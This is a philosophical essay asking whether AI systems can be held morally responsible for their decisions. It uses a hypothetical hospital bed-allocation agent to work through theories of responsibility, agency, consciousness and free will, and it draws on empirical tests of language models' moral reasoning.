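# Can artificial moral agents be held responsible for what they decide?

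## What it means to hold an agent responsible

An agent is morally responsible for an action when it is related to the action in such a way that others can fittingly praise or blame it. Philosophers have worked out most of their ideas about that relation by thinking about adult humans and contrasting them with small children and animals. Software now also makes choices that matter morally, often without a person approving each one. When such a choice does harm, people usually blame the developer, the owner or the operator, but they could also blame the system itself. *Transformations of Responsibility in the Age of Automation* (Coeckelbergh and Loh, 2020) reports that some writers expect autonomy, agency and responsibility to apply to artificial systems one day, while others think these concepts fit only humans.

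In an example this report calls the bed case, a hospital has put an AI agent in charge of assigning beds. One intensive-care bed is free, and two patients need it. The agent reads both patients' files, weighs how badly each one needs the bed against how likely each is to survive with it, and gives the bed to the patient with the better chance of survival. The other patient dies. The files were accurate, nobody had tampered with the agent, and no doctor had to approve the decision.

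### Causing, owing and being to blame

Some ordinary uses of "responsible" have little to do with blame. A responsible child is a dependable one, and a night porter is responsible for the doors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* sets both uses aside, classing the first as a virtue and the second as a role. The hospital's system is responsible in the role sense, since its job is to assign beds, but it doesn't follow that the system is to blame if it does the job badly.

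Causal responsibility is also easy to establish, but it is insufficient for moral responsibility. Coeckelbergh and Loh give the example of the sun, which is responsible for melting candle wax only in a metaphorical sense, because nobody can ask it to explain itself. Someone who calls a person responsible for a killing wants that person to explain it and accept guilt. Even a person who causes harm may be blameless, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility*, where someone flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. A causal link is still usually necessary. *Computing and Moral Responsibility*, in the same encyclopedia, lists it with knowledge and freedom among the conditions that most analyses share. In the bed case, the system's decision and the illness are both causes of the death, so the system meets the causal condition, as a broken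 ventilator would.

Coeckelbergh and Loh use a thief to illustrate the structure of legal responsibility. The thief is responsible for stealing a book, to a judge, towards the book's owner, under the criminal code. If moral norms take the place of the criminal code, the responsibility is moral. Legal and moral responsibility often coincide, but a legislature can create legal liability by statute, and many legal systems make a manufacturer pay for a defective product whether or not anyone was at fault. A parliament could in principle make AI systems liable for damages, but that would not show that any of them had done wrong.

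Being responsible also differs from being held responsible. To hold someone responsible is to respond to them with, for example, resentment or a demand for an apology, and people can get this wrong. Shoemaker (2017) discusses an objection by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who imagine one society that does not hold women responsible for what they do and another that does hold people with profound intellectual disabilities responsible. They argue that both societies would be mistaken, which seems to require some fact about who is responsible. R. Jay Wallace, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia entry describes, thinks that such facts depend on our practices. But he also asks when it is fair to hold someone responsible, and a society can misjudge fairness.

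Surveys of public opinion about machines therefore have limited force. Arvan (2022), in *Varieties of Artificial Moral Agency and the New Control Problem*, cites research in which laypeople were ready to call the actions of unsophisticated AI wrongful but tended to reserve blame for systems able to understand what others think and feel. This is good evidence about when people hold machines responsible, but it leaves open whether they are right to do so.

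### Attributability, answerability and accountability

Philosophers also disagree about how many things "morally responsible" means. Three candidates recur.

An act belongs to an agent, in the sense called attributability, when it shows what the agent values or cares about. If a man mocks a colleague's stammer over lunch, the remark shows his cruelty, and the others at the table think less of him for it. An insult shouted because of a neurological tic would not show what the speaker values or cares about.

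One sense of responsibility is answerability, which means being open to a fair demand for reasons. If a teacher gives one pupil a detention and lets another off for the same offence, the first pupil's parents can fairly ask why, and the teacher ought to have an answer. Smith (2012), in *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, gives height and heartbeat as examples of things people are not answerable for. It makes no sense to demand that people justify these, because neither reflects a judgment about what is worth doing.

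An agent is accountable when it is open to blame, sanction or a demand for repair. Suppose a neighbour promises to feed a cat over the weekend and doesn't bother. The owner comes home angry, and the neighbour owes an apology and perhaps the vet's bill. Because accountability exposes people to unwelcome treatment, it raises questions of fairness that a judgment of character does not. Gary Watson, who distinguished accountability from attributability, thought that a person whose terrible upbringing made it very hard to respect moral standards might have a claim to milder blame, even though their actions were truly their own.

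In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (2011), Shoemaker argued that these are three distinct conceptions of responsibility and that a complete theory needs all of them. His later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, applies the idea to people who seem responsible in some ways and not in others. According to Talbert's (2016) review of the book, Shoemaker thinks that psychopaths can deserve disdain for their cruelty without being accountable for it, because they lack the empathy to take in what an angry victim is demanding of them. Some adults with mild intellectual disabilities are the reverse case, since it may be unfair to criticise their poor judgment but fair to expect them to feel what they have done to someone.

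Smith replies that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility. On her view, attributability without answerability is not responsibility, and accountability is just answerability in cases where the agent has violated an obligation to somebody.

If Shoemaker is right, a machine could be responsible in part. The hospital's system compared two patients and chose between them, so it might be appropriate to demand its reasons, yet it might have too little empathy to be a fit target for a grieving family's anger. If Smith is right, responsibility can't be divided this way, and the system's responsibility depends on whether its choice reflects an evaluative judgment of its own. Shoemaker's version seems more useful to start from, if only because it lets us test each claim about a machine separately. Even if an argument shows that a machine cannot deserve punishment, the machine may still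 be answerable for its choices.

### Aristotle's two conditions

The conditions for responsibility are much older than the term. Aristotle observes in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people praise and blame voluntary actions but pardon and sometimes pity involuntary ones. Compulsion and ignorance make an action involuntary, so a voluntary action is one that originates in an agent who is aware of the particular circumstances.

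For Aristotle, an act is compelled only if its "moving principle" lies outside the person and the person contributes nothing, as when someone is carried off by the wind or by captors. Pressure alone does not make an act compelled. A captain who throws cargo overboard in a storm would never do so in calm weather, but he chooses to at that moment, so Aristotle counts the act as closer to voluntary than involuntary. Aristotle also rejects the excuse that pleasant things compel us from outside. He argues that people do everything for the sake of something pleasant or noble, so the excuse would make every action compelled.

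Ignorance excuses an agent only when it concerns the particular facts of the action. Aristotle mentions a man who fired a catapult when he only meant to show how it worked, and someone who killed a person with a drink meant to save him. Not knowing what one ought to do in general is no defence, because people are blamed for that kind of ignorance. Ignorance is also no defence when the agent is at fault for it. Aristotle notes that lawmakers doubled the penalties for offences committed while drunk, because the offender could have stayed sober.

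On a minimal reading, a machine can easily meet both conditions. The process that selected the patient ran inside the hospital's system, and the system had accurate data about both people. But Aristotle did not think that meeting these conditions made an agent fully responsible in the modern sense. He held that children and animals act voluntarily but do not choose, because choice requires deliberation. Anton (2016) argues in *Sculpting Character* that the two criteria have troubling exceptions even as an account of the voluntary, and that they need a third idea of Aristotle's, that the action is "up to us". The hardest part of the subject is still to explain what an action needs, besides an inner origin, to be up to the agent.

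Modern philosophers have developed Aristotle's two conditions into the control condition and the epistemic condition. The control condition requires that the action was up to the agent and came from it in the right way. Theories differ over whether this takes an ability to do otherwise or a process that responds to reasons. The epistemic condition requires that the agent knew, or could be expected to know, what it was doing and what might follow. According to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually treat the two as separately necessary and together sufficient for responsibility. The entry's notes mention a minority who treat knowledge as part of control.

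The entry illustrates the epistemic condition with a man called John, who presses a button on a gym wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks an arm. If John mistook the button for a light switch, he seems blameless. But if he made that mistake because he ignored a conspicuous warning sign above the button, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers would say it no longer excuses him. The same reasoning applies to the bed case if a laboratory had swapped the two patients' blood samples. The system would have based its decision on false information, with no way to detect the error, so it would have a good defence if it could be blamed at all.

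### Excuses and exemptions

*Freedom and Resentment*, an influential lecture by Strawson (1962), begins with the feelings people have when others treat them well or badly. Strawson remarks that if someone treads on my hand by accident while trying to help me, it may hurt as much as if they had done it out of contempt, but I will not resent it in the same way. Resentment is a reaction to the attitude behind the act, and it rests on a demand that others show a reasonable degree of goodwill.

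Two kinds of plea can remove resentment. Following Watson, philosophers now call them excuses and exemptions. Excuses, such as "He didn't know" and "He was pushed", mean that the person did not fail to show goodwill on this occasion, though others can still demand it of him. Exemptions, such as "He's only a child", remove that demand. Strawson says that we then move towards an "objective attitude", in which we see the other person as someone to manage, treat or train. We can fight or negotiate with such a person, but we can't really quarrel or reason with them.

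Someone can deny that a machine is responsible by claiming either an exemption or an excuse. If the dead patient's family blames the hospital's system, someone might reply that machines are not the kind of thing that can be responsible. That would be an exemption, and it would cover every decision that any such system ever makes. Someone might instead offer the excuse that a hacker had altered this system on the night in question, but an excuse makes sense only for an agent that could otherwise be responsible. Anyone who wants to excuse the machine because of the hack must therefore first show that such systems are not exempt. If they are exempt, the hack is still important because it helps identify the human culprit.

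Strawson's own categories are less clear-cut than the modern labels "excuse" and "exemption". He puts "He was acting under post-hypnotic suggestion" and "He wasn't himself" in the same broad group as the plea about the child, though in a subgroup that he discusses only briefly. Some hacks look much like hypnosis. If an excuse concerns one action and an exemption concerns the agent, a hack that takes over a single decision belongs with the excuses, but one that rewrites the system for months is harder to classify.

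A more serious difficulty is explaining what exempts anyone from responsibility. Russell, in *Free Will and Moral Sentiments*, objects that Strawson conflates being abnormal or immature with being incapable, and says very little about which capacities matter. The objection is especially relevant to machines, because every machine is abnormal by human standards. If abnormality were enough, every machine would be exempt. If incapacity is what counts, a defender of the exemption has to name the capacity that machines lack. Russell describes Wallace's attempt to identify the relevant capacities as the power to grasp and apply moral reasons and the power to regulate one's behaviour by them. One could at least look for these powers in a machine.

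### Autonomous systems and moral agents

Engineers routinely describe their systems as autonomous, but this doesn't mean that the systems have the second power. In computer science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, autonomy tends to mean the ability to carry out complex tasks independently, in unpredictable environments and for long periods. In moral philosophy, an autonomous person acts on thoughts and motivations that are authentically their own and can control their behaviour. The hospital's system, as described, is autonomous in the engineering sense because no doctor had to approve its choice. Showing that it is also autonomous in the moral sense is harder and requires a separate argument.

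"Moral agent" also has several meanings. In the broad sense, an agent is anything that acts to bring something about, which may include a cat or a chess program. Arvan describes a range of stricter definitions for moral agents. The weakest requires only the ability to conform to moral requirements, even from fear of punishment. The strongest, which derives from Kant, requires the ability to rise above one's feelings and act for the sake of the moral law. Some philosophers also require that a moral agent be accountable for some of its conduct, but this would settle by definition whether artificial moral agents can be responsible. It is better to use "artificial moral agent" for an artificial system that can recognise moral considerations and let them guide what it does, and "responsible agent" for one that others can fairly hold morally responsible.

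James Moor's classification, which Arvan relays, shows how wide the range is between the two. At the bottom are machines that merely have ethical effects, such as computers with the millennium bug. Next come machines with ethical considerations built into their design, such as a cash machine that gives out the right amount of money. Moor's explicit ethical agents apply general principles of conduct and adjust them to the situation. His full ethical agents have the features we normally attribute to ourselves, including consciousness, intentionality and free will. The hospital's system, which weighs need against the chance of survival, looks like an explicit ethical agent. But honesty plays no part in how a cash machine works, even though it never short-changes anyone, and a sceptic will say that patients' needs likewise play no part in how the hospital's system works.

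## Whether a machine can have the understanding that responsibility requires

Someone who compares the hospital's system to a cash machine thinks it has no moral understanding, however sensible its choices are. Whether they are right depends on what an agent must understand to be responsible. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) sets out three conditions for responsibility, adapted from his earlier work with the philosopher Philip Pettit. First, the agent must have moral agency, meaning that it can judge which of its choices are right or wrong and respond appropriately to those judgments. A dog lacks moral agency because it acts on its goals but can't judge its choices morally. Second, the agent must have the information it needs to assess its choices, or reasonable access to it. A prisoner whose captors keep all news from him may lack this knowledge through no fault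 of his own. Third, the agent must have the control required to choose between its options. List assumes that these conditions, perhaps after some fine-tuning, are necessary and sufficient.

### The argument from corporations

List's case that a machine could meet these conditions starts with companies. One of Pettit's examples is the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found the ferry company sloppy from top to bottom, but the law held nobody responsible to a degree that seemed to match the disaster. Theorists of group agency often conclude that the company itself was responsible. List warns that the lack of a human culprit can't establish this by itself, because a hurricane isn't responsible for the damage it does, even when no human is responsible either.

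List argues that companies can meet the conditions for responsibility. He thinks some groups really are agents, because social scientists can't explain what a firm or a state does without ascribing goals and beliefs to it. If we can't explain a thing's behaviour without supposing that it has some property, we have a provisional reason to think it has that property. A well-organised firm can also assess its own conduct, for example through an ethics committee and a compliance department, and outsiders can challenge it with reasons and get reasons back. Pettit calls such an agent "conversable". If firms can do all this, a responsible agent needn't be an individual human being. List sees no conceptual reason why an electronic system couldn't do it too, though in 2021 he didn't think any existing system did.

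The obvious problem with the analogy is that companies have human members and the hospital's system does not. If a firm's ethics committee recognises that a toy could choke a child, that is because its members recognise it. List concedes that a firm may be conversable only because its staff are, and that a machine would need some other mechanism. He replies that different mechanisms can produce conversability, just as they can produce agency, so what matters is whether the firm or the machine has it.

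He can add that a group's judgments are not always those of its members. Suppose a committee of three will approve a treatment only if it is safe, effective and affordable, and it decides each point by majority vote. One member doubts that the treatment is safe, another that it is effective, and the third that it is affordable. Each point passes by two votes to one, so the committee approves a treatment that every member would have rejected. List and Pettit have proved general results of this kind, which make it harder to treat the group's decision as simply the members' decision.

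Still, every one of those votes was cast by a person who understood the word "safe". The example supports the claim that a responsible agent need not be an individual human, but not the claim that an agent could understand right and wrong without containing anyone who does. Some philosophers also reject the premise about companies. List cites Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who deny that groups or robots can be morally responsible. Someone who accepts the premise would still need to ask whether the hospital system's own mechanism can do what people do inside a firm.

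### Mental states and consciousness

Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders avoided the problem of understanding by arguing in 2004 that a thing can be a moral agent without having any mental states. On their view, a system qualifies if it interacts with its surroundings, can change its state without an outside prompt, can change the rules by which it does so, and can cause moral good or harm. Moral agency in this sense does not imply responsibility. If the hospital's system caused harm, engineers ought to repair it or switch it off, but nobody would need to decide whether it was to blame.

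In *Artificial Moral Agency*, Gudmunsen (2023) objects to separating moral agency from responsibility, arguing that people ordinarily ascribe moral agency only to agents who are generally responsible for their actions. The dispute is partly about what "moral agency" means. Floridi and Sanders offer a reasonable way to decide which machines need supervision, but their definition does not settle whether those machines can be held responsible.

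Gudmunsen also thinks that we can admit machines without giving up on mental states, on a functionalist view that identifies a mental state by what it does. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller (2021), in *First-person representations and responsible agency in AI*, treat belief this way. To believe that a bed is free is to be ready to draw conclusions from that, sincerely report it, and act on it. The philosopher John Searle objected that a computer's states are about beds and patients only because its conscious makers interpret them that way. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller reply that most theorists now explain representation without appealing to consciousness. On one such account, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and the system uses the information to succeed at a task that evolution or learning has shaped it to do. By that standard, the hospital's system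 could represent the free bed, though it would take more to show that it represents the bed's moral importance.

Himma sets a more demanding standard in *Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency*. He says that knowing right from wrong requires a moral agent to understand concepts such as "wrong" and "permissible", grasp basic principles such as the one against harming innocent people, notice which facts make a principle relevant, and apply it correctly to clear cases. Himma finds it reasonable to think that all of these abilities presuppose consciousness, although none of their descriptions mentions it. His main reason is that holding a being accountable through praise or punishment is rational only if it can experience states such as pride and shame.

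Gudmunsen answers with what he calls the epistemic challenge. He argues that people competently recognise moral agents without knowing whether those agents are conscious, so consciousness can't be a condition of moral agency. One objection is that we do seem to know that other humans are conscious. Another is that a concept can have a condition that is very hard to check. People used the word "gold" competently for centuries before anyone could test for an atomic number. Gudmunsen responds by restricting the challenge to non-humans, whose consciousness may be indeterminate as well as unknown. The restriction seems to weaken the argument, because people have had much less practice at recognising non-human moral agents, and it isn't clear that they are competent at it.

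Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller argue instead that responsibility requires only access consciousness, one of two kinds of consciousness distinguished by the philosopher Ned Block. A state is access-conscious if its content is available for reasoning and for guiding action. It is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be in it, as with toothache. A driver who is thinking about something else can stop at every red light on the way home because information about the lights is guiding what she does. If she hits a cyclist while distracted, we hold her responsible, even though she wasn't consciously thinking about cyclists.

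This is a good argument against requiring a conscious thought behind every responsible act. It is weaker against Himma, because the driver is a conscious being throughout and can feel terrible about the cyclist afterwards. But Himma's remark about pride and shame concerns praise and punishment, so a machine without feelings might still be answerable for its choices.

If Himma is right that moral agency requires consciousness, the hospital's system probably can't be held responsible. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of AI researchers. Their median estimates were a 1% chance that AI systems with subjective experience existed in 2024 and a 70% chance that such systems would exist by 2100.

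### Knowing that the action is one's own

Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller say that an agent who is responsible for an action must be aware of the action, of whether it is right or wrong, of its likely consequences and of the alternatives. They see no obstacle to a machine representing consequences and alternatives, which computers often predict better than people do. They also think a machine could label actions as permissible or impermissible and correct the labels with feedback. But they worry that a machine may lack awareness of the action, because the agent has to be aware of it as its own.

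Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller illustrate this with Marta, who lives through an epidemic in which a new substance changes the colour of infected people's noses. She takes it, misjudges the colour of her nose in the mirror because the light has changed, and sets off for the cinema believing she is healthy. A neighbour shouts that Marta is going to the cinema with COVID-19. If Marta doesn't realise that the neighbour means her, she knows that Marta is doing something wrong but not that she herself is. They would not hold her responsible.

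Marta lacks what philosophers call a first-person, or *de se*, thought. Extra facts about the world don't seem to supply it. Imagine two robots in a room, one talking and one beeping. Each knows every fact about the room that an outside observer could write down, but apparently neither can work out from these facts which robot it is. Similarly, the hospital's system might store the fact that "allocation agent 7" gave away the last bed, along with a rule that forbids what agent 7 did, and never connect either with itself.

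A functionalist will look at what first-person thoughts do, such as linking news about a particular agent to that agent's own conduct. Suppose the hospital's system receives a notice that agent 7 has been using outdated survival figures, and it responds by rechecking its own decisions. It then has something that works like the thought "that's me". Sebastián has proposed in other work that basic first-person representation comes from its role in helping a system maintain itself, as living things do, and a machine might be able to do that. Other philosophers explain first-person thought by conscious experience, which would bring back Himma's requirement of consciousness. Sebastián and Rudy-Hiller conclude that we can't tell whether machines could be responsible until we have a better theory of first-person thought, but they don't claim that machines lack it.

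Experiments provide limited support for the functionalist view. In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) reviews studies in which language models could partly recognise their own earlier outputs and could describe tendencies that researchers had trained into them. In another study, Lindsey inserted representations of known concepts into models' internal activity and measured the effect on what the models reported about themselves. The models had some ability to report on their internal activity, but it was highly unreliable.

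Fenoglio himself thinks that no such result could show that a machine is responsible. On his view, being responsible means having a position in a human practice where others can challenge what one says, demand a justification and impose sanctions. People confer that position, so no fact about a system in isolation could establish that the system has it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give machines that position.

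This is partly right, since a demand for reasons needs someone to make it. But a practice can include the wrong members, as it did in the imaginary society that held people with profound intellectual disabilities responsible. If a parliament included machines in the practice, people could still argue about whether they belonged there, and they would soon be arguing about what the machines could understand and do.

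### What tests of language models show

Researchers can test language models, the systems behind today's AI agents, for some of what Himma and List require. They distinguish a model's moral performance, meaning whether it gives acceptable answers, from its moral competence, which *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) describes as the capacity to give such answers for morally appropriate reasons. The distinction follows a 2026 *Nature* paper by Julia Haas and colleagues. UAB, the university of one of that paper's authors, gives allocating organ transplants as an example of a decision for which competence would matter. Freire and colleagues explain that Haas's group is concerned about a "facsimile problem," the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral question or reproducing patterns from its training data.

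Agreement with human verdicts is weak evidence of understanding. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar make this criticism of many existing tests in *Beyond Verdicts*. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) draw a comparison with arithmetic. A program that perfectly predicted how people answer arithmetic questions would repeat their mistakes, such as the belief that multiplying always makes a number bigger, and its predictions would not by themselves amount to understanding arithmetic.

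Kilov and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken all six. Each model had to pick out the morally relevant features of a story, weigh them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Nearly 600 people then compared pairs of answers. In the first experiment, which used twelve stories from published collections, no model did significantly worse than lay people on any of the five tasks, and four did significantly better at picking out the relevant features. GPT-4o did best at this, with a score equivalent to winning about 58% of its comparisons with the lay answers.

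The second experiment used twelve unpublished stories, which mixed relevant facts with irrelevant ones and which the researchers had stripped of morally loaded words. Three of the six models did significantly worse than lay people at finding the relevant facts, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score was equivalent to winning about 41% of comparisons. The other three showed no significant difference. The published stories seem to have made the task easier by leaving out irrelevant facts. The lay answers were a fairly tough standard, though, because the researchers had chosen the best one for each story.

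More recent results are more favorable. *MoReBench* (Handoko, Siegel and Lee, 2026) introduces a benchmark that tests moral reasoning rather than final verdicts. According to *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), it has 1,000 dilemmas and 23,018 criteria that experts wrote for judging the reasoning, and its makers found that the usual laws relating a model's scale to its ability didn't predict its score. Even leading models met only about 60–75% of the criteria. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, suspected that the test was at fault, so they had models write the criteria for a good analysis, as the experts had done. In a sample of 100 dilemmas, the lists by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 covered 83.6% to 89% of the content of the experts' lists.

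Zhu and Lazar also found that 44% of the human criteria were too specific by the benchmark's own rules. After they had two models rewrite these, the average score of thirteen models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of that rise is to be expected, since more general criteria are easier to satisfy. The small model LLaMA 3.1 8B covered 86.2% of the human content, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but scored only 53.5 when it had to write its own analysis. This suggests that a model can know what philosophers tend to mention without using it well, so writing a good list may not take much understanding. Zhu and Lazar accept that their results don't settle whether models reach their judgments for the right sort of reasons.

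In a 2026 study by Shaw and colleagues, incidental emotional details shifted models' moral judgments by more than 30%, even when the case was fairly clear. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) proposes testing for this weakness by changing details that ought to make no moral difference and checking whether a model still picks out the same moral features. Such a test seems a better guide to competence than a score for good answers, because a model that relies on memorised phrases is less likely to pass it.

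Other researchers look inside the models. One series of studies began by training simple classifiers, called probes, on a model's internal activity. The probes could distinguish moral from neutral content from the model's earliest layer onwards. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) continues the series by examining how models separate different kinds of moral concern. This is some evidence that a model's moral knowledge goes beyond the words it prints. But Freire and colleagues point out that information can be present in a model without the model using it robustly. For example, a probe might find a patient's suffering represented in the hospital's system even if that information had no effect on who got the bed.

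A model that did well on all these tests could no longer be exempted from responsibility on the ground that it can't tell what matters morally. It wouldn't need to be perfect. Professional philosophers did no better than lay people in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, and both groups are plainly competent enough to be responsible for what they do. Good results would not show that the model is conscious or has first-person thoughts, either of which responsibility may require, or that it acts on what it recognises. The tests require a moral analysis of a written case, whereas the hospital's system has to notice what matters while assigning a bed.

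### Foreseeing a death

An agent can know that needless deaths are bad without knowing that its action will cause one. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) defines what an agent has to foresee in terms that a programmer could build into a machine. It uses causal models, which are sets of variables linked by equations. One can change the value of one variable, such as which patient gets a hospital bed, and calculate what values the other variables would have had.

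In Beckers's general scheme, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it had control over its action, the action caused the outcome, and the agent believed it could have avoided responsibility by acting differently. The third condition, the epistemic one, makes the definition circular, so he restates it using probabilities. The agent meets it if it believed that another available action would have made the outcome less likely.

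Call the patient who got the bed Ruth and the one who died Omar. Suppose the system made these estimates before it chose:

| Patient | Chance of death with the bed | Chance of death without it |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Omar | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The system gave Ruth the bed, which left Omar with a 0.9 chance of dying. It believed that the other choice would have cut this to 0.5, so it meets the epistemic condition for responsibility for Omar's death.

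Whether the system's choice meets the causal condition depends on Omar's illness. Roughly, Beckers counts an action as a cause if it is a necessary part of some set of conditions that guarantees the outcome, and if an alternative would not have led to the outcome by the same route. If the bed never harms a patient, the estimates imply a 0.5 chance that Omar would die whatever happened, a 0.4 chance that only the bed would save him, and a 0.1 chance that he would live without it. If he dies and the bed would have saved him, the system's choice caused his death and the system is responsible for it. Otherwise he would have died anyway, so the system did not cause his death and is not responsible for it, whatever it believed.

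Beckers also defines degrees of responsibility. The main part is the increase in the probability of the outcome, which for Omar's death is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. He adds the increase in the probability of causing the outcome, multiplied by a weight α that he leaves open. That increase is also 0.4, so the total is 0.4 + 0.4α. If the system had given Omar the bed and thereby caused Ruth's death, its degree of responsibility would have been 0.6 + 0.6α. The system chose the option with the lower figure, but it would have been responsible for a death either way. For Beckers, however, responsibility is only a precondition of blame. Deciding whether to blame the system would also require considering what its choice prevented, and here it probably saved Ruth.

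Suppose each member of a firing squad is certain that the others will shoot. No member believes that holding fire would make the prisoner's death less likely, so the epistemic condition as stated so far would clear them all of responsibility. Beckers finds that unacceptable, so he adds that if two actions make the outcome equally likely, an agent also satisfies the condition by choosing the one it thinks is more likely to be a cause. A soldier who shoots is then responsible, because he could have avoided being a cause of the death.

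The definition handles honest mistakes well. If a laboratory had swapped the blood samples, and the system had therefore put Omar's risk at 0.1 with or without the bed, it would not be responsible for his death. But by the same definition, it would not be responsible even if it had reached that figure by skipping half of Omar's file. Beckers uses the probabilities the agent assigned, not the ones it should have assigned, so his definition does not account for culpable ignorance like that of the man who ignored the warning sign above the treadmill button. It also does not require moral understanding. A program that estimated the chance of rain and the chance of death in the same way, and cared about neither, could satisfy it.

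Beckers deliberately sets the control condition aside. He proposes that any action of a current AI system counts as under the system's control if it results from the correct operation of the program, a standard by which a cash machine also controls how much money it gives out.

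## When a decision counts as the machine's own

Responsibility requires more control than a cash machine has, but not control over everything that led to an action. Nobody chooses their genes or upbringing, yet courts still distinguish a planned killing from harm done while sleepwalking. Philosophers disagree about what the planner has that the sleepwalker lacks. Christian List thinks the planner had other options and chose among them. John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza think the killing came from the planner's own way of making decisions, which was sensitive to reasons, and that it doesn't matter whether he could have done anything else. The hospital's system might meet one account's requirement for control but not the other's.

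### Choosing between options

List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, says that an agent has free will if and only if it meets three conditions. It must have intentional agency, meaning that it pursues goals based on states such as beliefs and desires. It must have alternative possibilities, meaning that it could take different courses of action. And it must have causal control, meaning that its beliefs, desires and intentions make the difference to what it does. He applies the same conditions to people, animals and machines.

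On this account, a belief is a representation of how things are, and a desire is a representation of how they are to be. The hospital's system seems to have both, since it estimates each patient's chances and aims at a better outcome. To test whether such descriptions are true, List adapts the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of the "intentional stance", which means explaining a thing's behaviour by treating it as an agent with beliefs and goals. Dennett held that anything we can usefully predict in this way is an agent by definition, but List treats a successful explanation only as evidence of agency, as he does with companies.

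A sceptic may object that a language model has no stable beliefs, because it only produces text that statistically fits its input and may give two users different answers. List replies with an argument by Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann that accurate beliefs might help a model predict text, so training could produce them as a by-product. Whether a given system has beliefs is then largely an empirical question.

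The condition of alternative possibilities follows from the same kind of explanation. If we say that the system gave Ruth the bed because it compared her with Omar and preferred her, we assume that it had two patients to choose from. Economists similarly assume that shoppers have options when they explain what shoppers buy. An option can be real even if everyone knows that the agent will reject it. List dislikes alcohol, so his friends can predict that he will order a soft drink, but he could still order wine.

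For causal control, one of the agent's mental states must be a "difference-making cause" of the action. This requires two counterfactuals to be true:

1. If the agent did not have that state, it would not perform the action.
2. If the agent had that state in other similar circumstances, it would also perform the action.

In List's example, he raises his arm in a committee vote because he intends to vote yes. Without that intention he would have kept his arm down, and with it he would have raised his arm even in a different chair or a colder room. In the bed case, the relevant state is the system's judgment that Ruth has the stronger claim. If the system would not have given her the bed without that judgment, and would still have given it to her with that judgment on a different ward, then the judgment made the difference. The exact pattern of voltages in the computer's chips also led to the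 decision, but it explains the decision poorly, because many slightly different patterns would have had the same result.

A system can make a moral judgment and still lack control over what happens. Dai (2024) makes this point about language models in *Beyond Personhood*, using List and Pettit's requirement of control. If the system judged that Omar should have the bed, but the ward's software accepted only the patient with the higher survival score, the system's judgment would have no effect.

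One might also object that the hospital's system never acts on its own, because it does nothing until somebody reports a free bed. The philosopher Sven Nyholm argues that such machines act only as part of a collaboration that humans start and supervise. List replies that a system can have free will while it is making choices and be dormant the rest of the time. This seems right about control, since a doctor who works only when her pager goes off still controls what she prescribes.

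### How a deterministic program can have options

A computer program seems to leave no room for alternatives. Given the complete state of the machine, including any number it uses to generate randomness, the code allows only one next step. Determinism is the similar claim that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, allows only one future. Many philosophers are compatibilists, who think free will is consistent with determinism, and some of them reach this view by dropping the requirement that the agent could have done otherwise. List keeps the requirement, so he has to show that the hospital's system could have chosen Omar.

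His argument depends on the difference between a fine-grained description and a coarse one. Suppose the machine could be in any of four complete states, s1, s2, s3 or s4, just before it decides. In all four it has read the same files, made the same estimates and formed the same goals. The states differ only in details that no explanation of its choice would mention, such as the contents of some temporary memory. From s1, s2 and s3 the code gives Ruth the bed, and from s4 it gives Omar the bed. Each complete state has one possible future, but if we describe the machine only as an agent, all four are the same state, "weighing Ruth against Omar", which has two possible futures.

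List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, states this more generally. A history gives the complete state of the world at every time. Determinism holds if any two possible histories that agree up to some time t are the same throughout. A function σ maps each complete state to a coarser "agential" state, which describes only the agent and its surroundings in the terms of our best theory of agency. Several complete states can correspond to the same agential state. An action is agentially possible at t if the agent performs it in some possible history whose agential states match the actual ones up to t. Two histories can match in this way but differ in their finer details, so they can go on to include different actions even if determinism holds.

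Someone could accept the mathematics and still ask why the coarse description is the one that matters, since it leaves out the facts that settle what will happen. List borrows an answer from the linguist Angelika Kratzer. She imagines a judge who wonders whether a murderer could have acted otherwise. A professor objects that the question makes no sense, because given the whole situation, including all of the man's dispositions, he could not have. Kratzer thinks the professor has misunderstood the judge, who wanted to know what the man could have done given only certain aspects of the situation. List says the relevant aspects are the ones a good theory of human agency would mention.

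In *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (2019), Alexander Gebharter builds a probabilistic model from assumptions he says List is committed to, and concludes, against List, that physical determinism rules out doing otherwise at the level of agency. If he is right, the hospital's system has no options in List's sense, but neither would people in a deterministic world. The objection therefore gives no reason to treat the machine differently from its designers.

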